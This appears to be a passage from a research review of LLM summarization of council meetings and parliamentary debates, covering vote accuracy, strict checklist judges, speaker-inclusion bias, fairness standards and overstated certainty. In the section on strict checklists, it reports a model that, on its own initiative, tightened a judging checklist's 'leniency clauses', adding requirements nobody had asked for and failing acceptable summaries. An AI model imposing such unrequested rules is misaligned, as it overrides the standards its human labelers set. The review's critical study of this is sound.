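The other disagreement was over a vote in Compton, which the assistant recorded as 4-0-0 and the model as 0-4-0. Martin and Venugopal attribute this to confusion about the order of the columns, not a miscount. But the instructions required votes in favor to come first, so anyone who took the model's figure literally would think the council had unanimously rejected the item.

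This is probably the best evidence that a 2026 model can handle council decisions well, but it covers only seven meetings and one assistant. With only 50 tallies, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be as low as 86 percent. In the full dataset, 87 percent of votes were unanimous. If the seven meetings were typical, the 50 votes included only six or seven split ones, which are the hardest to get right and the ones residents most want to know about. The model also only had to report the totals, so a summary with the right count could still list Okafor among the supporters.

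Martin and Venugopal conclude that most of the disagreement about issues came from routine procedure, such as consent calendars, which are lists of uncontroversial items that a council passes in a single vote. Their breakdown only partly supports this. Of the 28 issues that the model missed outside Santa Barbara, ten were on the agenda, and several of those were procedural. Most of the other 18 were public comments that the assistant had listed one by one and the model had grouped into broader topics. In Compton, for example, one man asked for help finding his missing daughter, and another speaker asked for a job with the city.

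Grouping the comments makes sense for a study of policy topics. The instructions also told both the model and the assistant to leave out anything that drew neither a vote nor a comment from the council, so the model may have followed them more closely. But a resident who wants to know whether anyone mentioned the missing daughter would not find out from a line about public safety. The high accuracy on votes is therefore weak evidence of how well a model reports what the public said.

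### When the labels are wrong

The mistake over the Santa Barbara vote shows why researchers can't always treat human labels as correct. Martin and Venugopal had the same problem when they checked which speakers were officials. There were 91 speakers whom the model labeled as officials and the researchers' assistants labeled as members of the public. Martin and Venugopal reviewed ten of these cases and found no clear mistake by the model, because the speakers plausibly seemed to be city staff giving presentations.

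In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) looked for wrong labels in two well-known collections of news summaries. They had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check every summary for hallucinations. Two people then reviewed 141 cases in which the models and the original label did not all agree. When both models contradicted the label, the reviewers agreed with the models in 15 of 21 cases in one collection and 55 of 63 in the other.

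The reviewers were two of the paper's authors, and they could see the models' explanations, which may have persuaded them. They also tended to call a summary hallucinated if there was any sign of inconsistency. A blind review would probably find fewer wrong labels. Still, some of a judge's apparent mistakes are likely to be wrong labels in the benchmark, so a reported accuracy of 85 percent could understate the judge's true accuracy.

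### When the checklist is too strict

A judge can also reject a summary that people consider acceptable. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied why this happens when a judge works through a checklist. They tested recent judges, Claude models from the 5.5 series, partly on 146 summaries of chats and meetings that people had labeled as consistent or inconsistent with the source.

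When Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave an overall verdict, it passed 91.1 percent of the consistent summaries and caught 76.0 percent of the inconsistent ones. When it used a checklist of ten general questions and a summary had to pass all of them, it caught 83.6 percent of the inconsistent summaries but passed only 76.7 percent of the consistent ones. With each added question, the model caught a few more inconsistent summaries and wrongly failed a few more consistent ones.

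The effect was far larger on a collection of 160 news summaries and answers to questions. The judge passed 80.6 percent of the texts that people had judged faithful when it gave an overall verdict, but only 41.2 percent when it answered the ten questions. One question ruled out any inference beyond what the source directly supported. Annotators had accepted light inferences of this kind, which are hard to avoid when answering a question from several passages. When the judge read the same ten requirements as a single paragraph and gave an overall verdict, it passed 75.0 percent of these texts.

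A long checklist can fail many good summaries even when each question looks reasonable. If each of ten questions wrongly fails 5 percent of good summaries, and these mistakes are independent, only about 60 percent of good summaries will pass all ten. A council that used such a checklist to choose which drafts a clerk should review would send the clerk many drafts that had nothing wrong with them.

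A judge that rejects nearly everything can still score well on a benchmark in which most summaries are flawed. Asgari and colleagues describe a checklist that passed only 5.6 percent of correct reports but would be 89 percent accurate on a collection in which 90 percent of the reports were flawed. Kirstein and colleagues' collection has a similar share, with errors in 169 of its 200 summaries. Reporting accuracy separately for correct and flawed summaries would make it easy to tell such a judge from a good one.

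Having a model revise its own checklist without labeled examples made the checklist worse. On the chat and meeting summaries, Claude Opus 5.5 first revised a checklist using 46 examples that people had labeled. The share of consistent summaries that passed rose from 72.5 to 78.4 percent, and the judge caught slightly more of the inconsistent ones. The model then reviewed the checklist again without labels, and the share of consistent summaries that passed fell to 54.9 percent. The model wrote in its notes that it had "tightened leniency clauses a literal judge could exploit", but those clauses reflected what the labelers had been willing to accept.

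A council would be wise to have a clerk label a few dozen summaries before writing the checklist, and to keep the model from adding requirements afterward. By labeling the summaries, the clerk would also settle questions that no general benchmark can, such as whether a summary must name every resident who spoke.

Judging wording strictly doesn't help with omissions unless the judge is also asked about them. In another part of the study, Asgari and colleagues wrote reports on invented computer systems and left an important finding out of some of them. When asked only for an overall verdict, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every report with a missing finding, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 75 percent. The researchers also tried a checklist with an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness. With Sonnet as the judge, it caught all 12 reports that omitted a problem the checklist's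 author hadn't known about. For a hearing, the equivalent question would be whether the summary leaves out anyone who took a position. A judge that answered it correctly would notice that Okafor is missing.

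## Experiments on whose views are included

Inclusion bias shows up only across many summaries, for example when they repeatedly leave out members of one party or people who speak in the middle of a debate. Measuring it requires many debates and a separate score for each speaker. The main evidence from spoken debate is the European Parliament study by Cunningham and colleagues.

### Fifty debates, summarized 2,000 times

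The researchers took 1,242 speeches by 708 speakers from 50 debates of 2005 and 2006. They chose such old debates because they needed official English translations, and the Parliament stopped translating its transcripts after that term. Five models summarized the debates: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and two much smaller models that anyone can download, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Google's Gemma 3. Each model used four methods:

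1. Read the whole transcript and write the summary in one step.
2. Do the same, with an added instruction to "give equal attention to all speakers in your summary".
3. Summarize every speech separately under fixed headings, such as the issue, the speaker's position, the arguments and any proposal, then combine these notes into a summary of the debate.
4. Write the same notes, merge all the positions into one text, all the arguments into another and so on, then write the final summary from the merged texts.

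Each model summarized every debate with all four methods, from both the English translation and the original multilingual transcript, for a total of 2,000 summaries (50 debates × 5 models × 4 methods × 2 transcripts). Debates averaged 25 speeches, so the fourth method takes about 30 steps per debate, compared with one for the first.

### Scoring a summary speaker by speaker

Cunningham and colleagues score a summary separately for each speaker, because a score for the whole summary can miss a misattributed view. The model Qwen3, which wrote none of the summaries, extracts whatever the summary attributes to one speaker. A program then compares the extract with that person's original speech.

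The comparison uses BERTScore, which turns each word into numbers that represent its meaning in context and looks for the closest match in the other text. Recall falls when parts of the speech have no match in the extract, which points to omission, and precision falls when parts of the extract have no match in the speech, which points to misrepresentation. If the summary never mentions a speaker, the extract is empty and the combined score is 0. For example, a summary of the Mill Lane hearing that left out Councilor Okafor would score 0 for her, even if it reported Doyle's similar objection in full.

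The researchers illustrate this with three people discussing office spending. John supports spending more on doughnuts, Paul calls this a waste of money, and Ringo wants to spend the money on pastries. The table compares their measure with two scores for the whole text, BERTScore and ROUGE-2 (which counts shared word pairs).

| Summary | ROUGE-2, whole text | BERTScore, whole text | BERTScore, speaker by speaker |
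|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's positions reversed | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Honest paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Both whole-text scores rank the accurate paraphrase last, below a summary that swaps two people's opinions. The new measure ranks the paraphrase second, but its score of 0.56 is only slightly higher than the swapped summary's 0.50. This is a weakness because language models paraphrase nearly everything.

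The averages make the problem look slightly worse than it is. Leaving out Ringo gives one score of 0 and two of about 0.77, which average 0.51. By the same arithmetic, if Ringo's part still scored 0.77 in the reversed summary, John and Paul scored only about 0.37 each. The measure therefore gives a reversed speaker a lower score than a paraphrased one, though a single score is weak evidence of which happened. It is more useful for comparing large groups of speakers. If summaries paraphrase everyone to about the same degree, paraphrasing lowers every group's score equally and the differences between groups remain.

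Two checks by the researchers suggest that the extraction step is reliable. Three experts examined Qwen3's extracts for 30 speakers and judged 96 percent of them accurate. Scores based on four different extraction models also correlated closely, at 0.74 or higher. Neither check tested whether BERTScore distinguishes faithful extracts from unfaithful ones.

### Speaking order

The researchers fitted a curve relating each speaker's score to when that person spoke. Applying their published coefficients to the start, middle and end of a debate gives these scores:

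| Model | First speaker, one step | Middle, one step | Last, one step | First, merged by theme | Middle, merged by theme | Last, merged by theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
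| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

When summarizing in one step, both Claude models represented the first speaker far better than any later speaker. Phi-4 and Gemma 3 represented the last speaker best and left out many of the middle speakers entirely. GPT-5 represented early speakers only slightly better than later ones.

Asking for equal attention did not reduce the order effect in any model. It also made GPT-5's summaries worse by this measure, lowering a middle speaker's score from 0.42 to 0.28. GPT-5 may have given each speaker one short line, which is too little to convey an argument, but the scores don't show whether it did.

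Merging the notes by theme made speakers' scores more even in all five models, partly by lowering the early speakers' scores. With Claude Sonnet 4, the middle speaker's score rose by about 0.08 and the first speaker's fell by about as much. Summarizing each speech first, without merging by theme, clearly helped only GPT-5. It made Phi-4's scores much less even, raising the last speaker's from 0.19 to 0.55 while the middle speaker's stayed at 0.08.

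The choice of model mattered more than the method. GPT-5 represented a middle speaker better in one step than any other model did with merging. If GPT-5 also wrote longer summaries, that could explain part of its lead, because a longer summary can include more people.

The study kept the speeches in their original order, so some of what it counts as bias may be sensible editing. Debates in the European Parliament usually begin with the member responsible for the report and the lead speaker of each party group, and a good human editor might also give these people more space. This can't explain all the results, since Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favored the end of the debate and the Claude models favored the beginning.

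Newer models probably depend less on order, at least when they look up facts. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the answer to a question in one of 20 documents and varied that document's position. In English, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 2.1 percentage points with the position, compared with 6.8 points for a very small model. Position had almost no effect on models that reasoned at length before answering.

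Summarizing is harder than finding one answer because the model has to divide limited space among everyone. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs*, Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) gave models several videos at once and rotated them so that each video appeared in every position. This separates the effect of position from that of importance, which are hard to tell apart when important speakers go first. With pairs of short household videos, GPT-5.4 covered the first video noticeably better and Gemini 3.1 Pro covered the second better. The weaker summaries tended to be vague rather than missing, for example mentioning a pit stop but not that the crew was changing tires. The effect of position was much smaller with four videos. Each setting used only 27 groups of videos, and the results showed no pattern that a council could use to predict which speakers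 a given model will cover less well.

The order of the input can also disadvantage a whole group. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Olabisi and Agrawal in which sorting tweets by dialect could make a summary favor whichever group came first. A chair who calls all the supporters of a rezoning before any opponents sorts a hearing in much the same way. A clerk could easily test for this by summarizing the hearing twice, swapping the two blocks of testimony the second time, and checking whether the opponents get more space in the second summary.

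### Language and party

The European Parliament study also compared speakers of different languages. The researchers sorted languages by how many Wikipedia articles each has, as a rough guide to how much of that language the models had seen in training. Speakers of languages with fewer articles scored lower with every model, though speaking order had a larger effect. In the middle of a debate, speakers of languages other than English scored clearly lower than English speakers with the two Claude models. Phi-4 and Gemma 3 showed no detectable gap, but only because they represented almost no mid-debate speakers well. Summarizing in stages brought no consistent improvement.

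The penalty remained when the models worked from official English translations, although Cunningham and colleagues had expected it to disappear. They suggest that the translations had already lost some meaning, because the Parliament often translated a speech into a common language first and from there into English.

The measure itself may partly explain the language result. It compares the English extract with the original speech, so a speech in Estonian is scored fairly only if the scoring software works as well in Estonian as in French. Such software is usually weaker in languages with little written material, and the researchers acknowledge both this limitation and the small number of speeches in those languages. The language result is therefore much less secure than the result on speaking order, and it has little bearing on a council that meets in one language.

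Both Claude models represented left-of-center party groups more fully than other groups. Phi-4 did too, but this appeared only when it summarized in stages, because its one-step summaries left out too many speakers for any party difference to show. The researchers report no such lean for GPT-5, and Gemma 3's one-step summaries were too poor to test.

Most of the party difference was in recall. The summaries included more of what left-of-center members had said but showed little sign of misreporting the other members. The evidence on misreporting is weaker than the evidence on omission because of how the researchers scored missing speakers. When a summary never mentions a speaker, they give that speaker a recall of 0 but a precision of 1, because the summary attributes nothing false to the person. A party whose members are often left out can therefore appear to be reported accurately.

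The party comparison accounts for speaking order but not for the length or subject of a speech. If left-of-center members spoke longer or made more concrete proposals, even a neutral summarizer might have included more of their material. The result is a good reason to check current models for a party lean, but it doesn't prove that the models tested preferred the left's opinions.

All these results come from debates held about 20 years ago and models released in 2025. Members of the European Parliament also give orderly, prepared speeches. Council meetings have more interruptions and their transcripts have more errors, so the same models might do worse on them.

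### Unusual opinions in written comments

Councils also collect written comments, sometimes hundreds on one question, and a short summary can't include every view. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests whose opinions AI summaries include, using a collection called DeliberationBank. For each of ten questions, on subjects such as tipping, refugees and health insurance, 300 people in the United States wrote an opinion. Five models then produced 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and judged one summary on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether policymakers should use it.

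The researchers used these human judgments to train a small scoring model, which then graded summaries by 18 language models. Its scores correlated with people's at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose LLM judge they tried. That correlation is still moderate, so the scores are better suited to comparing large groups of opinions than to judging how well a summary represents one person's opinion.

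To see how minority opinions fared, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about US tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. They defined a minority opinion in two ways. The first was an opinion that its holder said differed from most Americans'. The second was an opinion with unusual content, which the researchers used software to find. On tariffs, the software grouped people by whether they expected good effects, expected bad effects or were neutral, then selected the tenth of each group whose reasoning least resembled their neighbors'. On AI, it did the same within groups of opinions on similar topics.

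| Definition of a minority opinion | Gap on tariffs | Gap on AI |
|---|---|---|
| The writer says most people disagree | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| Software finds the content unusual | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The gap is how much lower minority opinions scored for representation, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the five-point scale that people used, a gap of 0.08 is about two-thirds of a point and 0.03 is about a quarter of a point. Using the second definition, the researchers repeated the test on all ten original questions and found an average gap of 0.036. When they picked the same number of opinions at random, the gap was only 0.001, so the size of the group doesn't explain it. The gap was similar across all 18 models, between 0.031 and 0.040, which suggests that a council could not avoid it by switching between them.

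The groups of people identified by the two definitions overlap by less than 10 percent. Someone who wrote that the effect of tariffs was uncertain and that more data was needed felt alone in that opinion, although many others had written something similar. The software instead flagged a person who thought tariffs would restart conversations about race, and another who used AI to help brew kombucha.

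Neither definition quite matches what a council means by dissent. Under the second, about a tenth of the people on each side always count as a minority because their reasons are unusual for that side. If only 50 people in 1,000 opposed a plan, about five of them would count as a minority and the other 45 as part of the majority. Okafor and Doyle both object to the rezoning because of flooding, so their reasoning is ordinary among opponents, however few opponents there are. The first definition depends on people correctly guessing what everyone else thinks. It also isn't clear that a good summary of 1,000 comments should mention the kombucha.

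These are written comments by people who never met, with no replies, interruptions or vote. The researchers also tested two models on lists of 500 and 1,000 comments and found no notable order effects. This differs from the European Parliament result, perhaps because the comments are short and many overlap, so a point a model misses in the middle of the list will often appear again.

### Opposition that shrinks

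*Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) tests whether summaries of European Parliament debates keep the arguments against a provision. A language model sorts sentences from the debate into those that support a numbered provision, attack it or do neither, and links arguments that support or attack one another. Each provision starts with a strength of 0.5, which rises with support and falls with attacks. The researchers do the same with a summary of the debate and compare the two strengths.

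One provision asked for an existing program of better regulation to continue. Its strength was 0.47 in the original debate, so members were almost evenly divided. Its strength rose to 0.89 in Claude Haiku's summary, because that summary kept three supporting points and only one objection. Claude Sonnet's summary kept six objections, and the strength was 0.54. Sonnet's summary was within 0.1 of the original strength for 40 percent of the provisions in that debate, and Haiku's for none. Ordinary BERTScore, applied to the whole text, was 0.84 for both summaries.

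A resident who read Haiku's version would think that members broadly agreed. Human records that list only votes can give the same impression, but readers know that a list of votes leaves out the arguments.

The researchers present this as a proof of concept, and it covers only two debates in detail. The sorting is also unreliable. The model's labels matched the human labels on 68 percent of test pairs, and the human annotators agreed with each other on only 77 percent. Some of the six objections have little to do with the regulation program, including one member's complaint that state aid wastes money. So the exact strengths deserve little trust. The difference between one objection and six is easier to believe because readers can count them in the two summaries.

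*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to stop models from smoothing over disagreement among film critics. The system first records whether each critic liked the plot, the acting and so on, and calculates the overall balance of opinion. A language model then writes the summary from that balance, not from the reviews. GPT-5 and one other model handled disagreement reasonably well without this first step, but other models did much worse, and calculating the balance first made results more consistent across models. Merging a debate by theme is similar in that it also organizes the opinions before the summary is written. A council could do the same by having the clerk, or a first pass of the software, list who supported and opposed each item.

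### What counts as fair coverage

In their first study, Cunningham and colleagues treat a summary as biased if it represents some groups of speakers less accurately than others. DeliberationBank tests whether summaries represent each opinion equally. Both studies therefore use equality between individuals as their standard, though other standards are possible.

*Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (2018) distinguishes equal representation, which gives every group the same amount of space, from proportional representation, which gives each group the same share as in the original text. It favors neither, because different uses may need different kinds of fairness. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2023) tests proportional representation, on the grounds that a summary should shorten a text without changing its mix of views.

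*Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024) measures how many of each side's distinct points a summary keeps, instead of how much space each side gets. By this standard, a summary of product reviews that keeps 80 percent of the distinct complaints but only half of the distinct compliments leans negative, however many people made each point. This standard and the proportional one gave very different results on the same data, so a vendor's claim that its summaries are "balanced" means little unless the vendor names the standard it used.

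*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) adapts another approach, from voting theory, to choose which comments to display. Under "justified representation", a group that agrees on something and is large enough must have at least one member whose view appears. The minimum size is the number of people divided by the number of places for comments. With 100 people and ten places, any group of ten who agree qualifies.

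The last standard is importance to the decision, but it is difficult to settle who or what decides which views are important. *Who Speaks Matters* (Tritella, Pozzi and Palmonari, 2026) describes a summarizer for the Italian Chamber of Deputies that combines this standard with equality. It writes one section for each of the ten parliamentary groups, whatever their size. Within a group, it gives the leading place to the deputy with the most authority on the topic, and it calculates authority from committee seats, past speeches, bills, profession and education. The researchers gave authority only a small weight when choosing which passages to use, because a larger weight could push out small groups with few senior members.

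Their system quoted somebody from 97 percent of the groups on average. Google's NotebookLM, which they instructed to cover every group, reached 95 percent, and six experts rated the two almost identically for fairness. The instruction worked, although asking for equal attention had failed in the European Parliament study. NotebookLM had an easier task than the one in that study, since the researchers had already selected the passages and labeled them by group. But its instruction was also more specific, and "write a section on each of these ten groups" is much easier to follow than "give equal attention to all speakers". A council could try giving the model a list of its members and requiring an entry for each one who spoke.

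Judging importance by authority works better for legislators than for residents. Doyle has no committee seat and has sponsored no bills, so a system like this would rank him near the bottom, even though he has water in his basement. The newer European Parliament study offers a better starting point for public hearings because it rates arguments by their connection to the proposal, regardless of who made them.

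### A 7 to 2 vote under each standard

Suppose the Mill Lane council meets on June 9 and approves the rezoning by 7 to 2, on condition that the developer first builds Councilor Brandt's retention basin. Five of the nine members speak. Brandt explains the basin, and Hall and Novak say the town needs homes. Okafor and Singh vote no, Okafor because the site floods and Singh because nobody has modeled the effect on Creek Street. The other four members vote yes without speaking. The summary has 90 words for the debate.

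| Standard | Words for supporters | Words for opponents | What a correct summary contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per speaker | 54 | 36 | 18 words for each of the five, with the need for homes stated twice |
| In proportion to support | 70 | 20 | The case for approval at length, and both objections in brief |
| Equal per side | 45 | 45 | As much on the objections as on the case for approval |
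| By importance to the decision | No fixed number | No fixed number | The basin condition and the missing flood model in full, and the need for homes in a clause |

If a summary divides space by number of speakers, a side can gain space by having more people speak, even if they add no new arguments. Had three of the silent members spoken only to agree with Hall, the supporters' share would have grown from 54 to about 68 words. Giving each side equal space avoids this, but a reader who skips the vote count might think the council was evenly divided.

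Proportional space gives the opponents 20 words, which is enough for "Okafor said the site floods; Singh said nobody had modeled the effect on Creek Street." If the summary is shortened to 45 words, they get ten, and the likely result is "Okafor and Singh opposed it because of flooding." That leaves out Singh's point that the council voted without knowing the effect on Creek Street.

Justified representation has the same limit. If the summary has room for three points, a view needs the support of three of the nine members, so the summary can leave out the two opponents. With room for five points, two members are enough, so the summary must include a line about flooding if both opponents would endorse it. Under a strict reading of these rules, a short enough summary can omit the opposition altogether.

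Selecting by importance works best for short summaries, because it cuts Hall and Novak's shared point before it cuts the basin. But an AI summarizer might wrongly omit the objections as unimportant because the rezoning passed anyway. If Creek Street floods next spring, residents will want to know that two members had warned the council and that it went ahead without a model.

For a council, the most defensible rule is probably that a summary should always give the vote with every member's name, then each distinct position with its main reason at least once, and use any remaining space for what matters most to the decision. The required parts take few words, and a clerk can check them against the list of members in a couple of minutes. This rule would have kept Okafor in both earlier Mill Lane summaries.

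Public comment needs a slightly different rule because residents don't vote at the meeting. If 12 residents speak against the rezoning and three speak for it, a proportional summary would report mostly opposition. That would be faithful to the hearing but a poor guide to what the town thinks, because the people who comment at council meetings are often unrepresentative of residents, as Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues (2026) note in *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government*. To avoid misleading readers, a summary can count the speakers on each side, as in "12 of the 15 residents who spoke opposed the rezoning", and then list each distinct reason once. It should not say that "residents opposed the rezoning", because that attributes the views of 12 speakers to the whole town.

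## Experiments on whether summaries keep a speaker's uncertainty

A summary can include every speaker and still make some of them sound more certain than they were. The Mill Lane engineer's "could" becomes "will", and the rest of the sentence stays the same. Researchers have measured how often language models make this kind of change with scientific papers, medical text and videos. A search of recent research papers found no direct test on hearings or council meetings.

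### How speakers show how sure they are

In *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings*, Goldin, Wigderson and colleagues (2025) devised a system for marking the many ways politicians avoid committing themselves, and applied it by hand to almost 5,000 sentences from the Knesset, Israel's parliament.

The most familiar marker of uncertainty is the hedge, a word or phrase that weakens a claim. One Knesset speaker describes a grant of "up to" 4,000 shekels, and if a summary left out "up to", readers would think everyone gets the full amount. Another says, "I don't remember that they ever approached me". A summary that reports that nobody approached the speaker replaces a statement about memory with a denial. If a document later proves that the approach took place, the speaker will appear to have lied.

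Speakers also pass on other people's claims. One sentence in the collection reports a Health Ministry announcement that the coronavirus would reach Israel sooner or later. If a summary leaves out the ministry, the prediction seems to be the speaker's own. Similarly, if Ruiz, the Mill Lane engineer, repeats the developer's estimate of how much water the basin will hold, the council needs to know that the number came from the developer, because only the developer can defend it.

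Goldin and colleagues also mark sentences that leave out who acted, since speakers often use them to avoid commitment. If a summarizer changes "The flood study was shelved" to "The council shelved the flood study," it adds an accusation against the council.

A speaker can be sure of her position and still attach a condition to it. Councilor Brandt is entirely sure of hers, but a summary that drops her condition about the basin makes her seem committed to a vote she may end up casting the other way. A test that looks only for lost hedges could miss this error.

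### Measuring a change in certainty

The most thorough experiment is the one by Belem and colleagues, who had language models reword single sentences and checked whether the new version sounded more or less certain. They write c for how much certainty a text expresses, from 0 to 1, and define the change as

δ = c(rewritten text) − c(original text)

If δ is above zero, the rewrite sounds surer than the original. The rate of certainty distortion is the share of rewrites in which δ is anything other than zero:

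CD = (rewrites with δ ≠ 0) / (all rewrites)

This rate counts increases and decreases alike, and a slight change counts as much as a drastic one.

Because c can't be measured directly, the researchers first tried existing software that scores each text separately, but it barely distinguished strong claims from weaker ones. It gave 0.997 to a sentence saying findings "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version saying they "strongly support" it. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.4 mini compare the two texts side by side, without telling it which was the original. The model chose one of five answers, from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, and the researchers counted a tie if the two answers favored different texts.

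To check the judge, the researchers had 129 people each rate 20 pairs from a set of 240. The raters often disagreed, with agreement of about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge's answers correlated with the average opinion at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical rater. The judge is therefore a better guide to the average reader's opinion than one person would be, but it isn't reliable enough to settle a council's dispute over a single line of the minutes.

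The judge also sometimes reports a change where there is none. When the researchers tested an earlier version, it reported a difference in 13 of 100 pairs that another model had written to be equally certain, so the lowest rates in the experiment may be mostly false positives. The same version caught 99 of 100 deliberate decreases in certainty and 91 of 100 deliberate increases.

### Results for five models

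Belem and colleagues used 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from chest X-ray reports. They chose half of the X-ray sentences for expressing uncertainty. Each model paraphrased all the sentences. It also rewrote the scientific ones as a *New York Times* journalist might and simplified the X-ray ones for patients. The table shows the percentage of rewrites in which certainty changed.

| Task | GPT-5.4 nano | Qwen3 8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Llama 3.3 70B |
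|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, paraphrased | 37.5 | 43.1 | 48.1 | 60.2 | 64.0 |
| Science, as news | 44.3 | 57.7 | 74.8 | 75.3 | 69.3 |
| X-ray, paraphrased | 25.8 | 31.1 | 29.1 | 24.3 | 38.3 |
| X-ray, simplified | 12.5 | 18.2 | 20.1 | 26.8 | 26.0 |
| Average | 30.0 | 37.5 | 43.0 | 46.7 | 49.4 |

Claude, Gemini and Qwen raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, on both science and X-ray texts. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama raised and lowered certainty about equally often on science texts. On X-ray texts, GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it, while Llama was the only model that clearly lowered certainty more often than it raised it.

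The results for the most tentative sentences matter most for testimony like Ruiz's. On scientific text, every model except GPT-5.4 nano made 50 to 75 percent of these sentences sound more certain, but made only 20 to 50 percent of the most confident sentences sound less certain.

Hedges take up space, so a model that shortens a sentence may drop them. Shorter rewrites did raise certainty more often, which suggests that summaries are at risk. But length doesn't fully explain the effect, because several models still raised certainty in about half of their news versions when the rewrite was within one word of the original length. They often did this by replacing a cautious verb with a stronger one, such as "discovered".

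A larger model helped in some cases. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 55.7 percent of its news rewrites, compared with 74.8 percent for the much smaller Haiku, but the two were almost equal on X-ray paraphrases. The full GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than its nano version on news. Newer models released since these tests, which ran from March to May 2026, may do better.

The researchers also added instructions to the prompt, ending with "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text." With all the instructions in place, the average rate at which the models changed the certainty of scientific text fell from 50.6 to 40.1 percent for paraphrases and from 64.3 to 41.9 percent for news. Increases no longer clearly outnumbered decreases. The instructions are worth adding, but the models still changed the certainty of about four sentences in ten, and an engineer whose warning is overstated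 isn't helped when someone else's is understated.

These results are for single sentences. In a smaller test on whole documents, the models paraphrased 500 academic abstracts or summarized them in one sentence, and reworded 800 X-ray reports. They changed the certainty of 15 to 25 percent of the claims in the abstracts and 2 to 5 percent of the sentences in the reports. In the abstracts, every model raised the certainty of a claim at least three times as often as it lowered it.

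These lower rates are probably a better guide to summaries than the sentence results, but they are less certain because the researchers had no human raters check this version of the judge. The rates for abstracts also combine summaries with full-length paraphrases, so they don't show how often the summaries alone went wrong.

### Rewriting a rewrite

Belem and colleagues also had each model paraphrase its own output, for up to five rounds in all. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 percent of the X-ray sentences after one round and 40 percent after five. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". Both changes are small, and a reader comparing each version with the one before it might accept them.

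In the scientific sentences, by contrast, most of the change came in the first round, and the rates then leveled off. The researchers didn't establish why, but one possible reason is that the X-ray sentences had about three times as many markers of uncertainty per 100 words, so there were more for the models to weaken.

Certainty could also build up in a summarizer that first takes notes on each speech and then merges them. This is an inference from the X-ray results, because Belem and colleagues tested repeated paraphrasing, not staged summaries. Each stage normally works only from the previous stage's output. If the first set of notes contains "will worsen flooding", nothing in the merging model's input shows that Ruiz said "could", so any hedge the model added would be a guess.

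If each stage strengthened 10 percent of the hedged statements that reached it, and no later stage restored a hedge, about 27 percent of the hedged statements would be too strong after three stages. Shortening at every stage could raise that share. But if statements from hearings change more like the scientific sentences did, most of the strengthening would happen in the first set of notes, and later stages would add little.

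A developer could reduce the risk by adding a separate line to the notes for how sure the speaker was and any conditions the speaker attached. The last stage could also compare its draft with the transcript instead of relying on the notes. Both precautions take little work compared with correcting the public record afterward.

### Human writers and claims that are too broad

People strengthen claims too. Belem and colleagues cite earlier studies that found inflated claims in around 30 percent of scientific findings reported in the media. When they ran their own judge on human-written news reports of the findings in their experiment, it detected a change in certainty, up or down, in 23.9 percent, compared with 44.3 to 75.3 percent for the models' news versions. The comparison is uncontrolled, because the journalists may have known more about the research than one sentence could tell them.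 Science journalists also have more reason than council clerks to make a finding sound exciting, so the rate of inflated claims in ordinary minutes may well be below 30 percent.

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) offers a fairer comparison with human writers. Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries of scientific papers, written by ten models, and looked for claims broader than those in the originals. They counted three kinds of overgeneralization: dropping a limit on who or what the result covered, changing a result from the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation. In one example, the original wording was that drinking coffee "did not result in significantly more" of a certain type of extra heartbeat. The summary changed this to coffee "does not significantly increase" them, which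 presents the result of one experiment as a general fact about coffee.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for a service that briefs doctors on new research. The experts' summaries were not reliably broader than the articles. The odds that a summary contained a broad claim were nearly five times as high for the models as for the experts. This is a ratio of odds, so it doesn't mean the models made five times as many broad claims.

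Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad claim. When the researchers simply asked for a summary, the number rose to 89 with Llama 3.3, 65 with ChatGPT-4o, 46 with DeepSeek and 31 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All of these models are now old. The standard is also strict, since a change of tense is enough for a claim to count as broad, and many readers wouldn't object to a phrase like "coffee does not".

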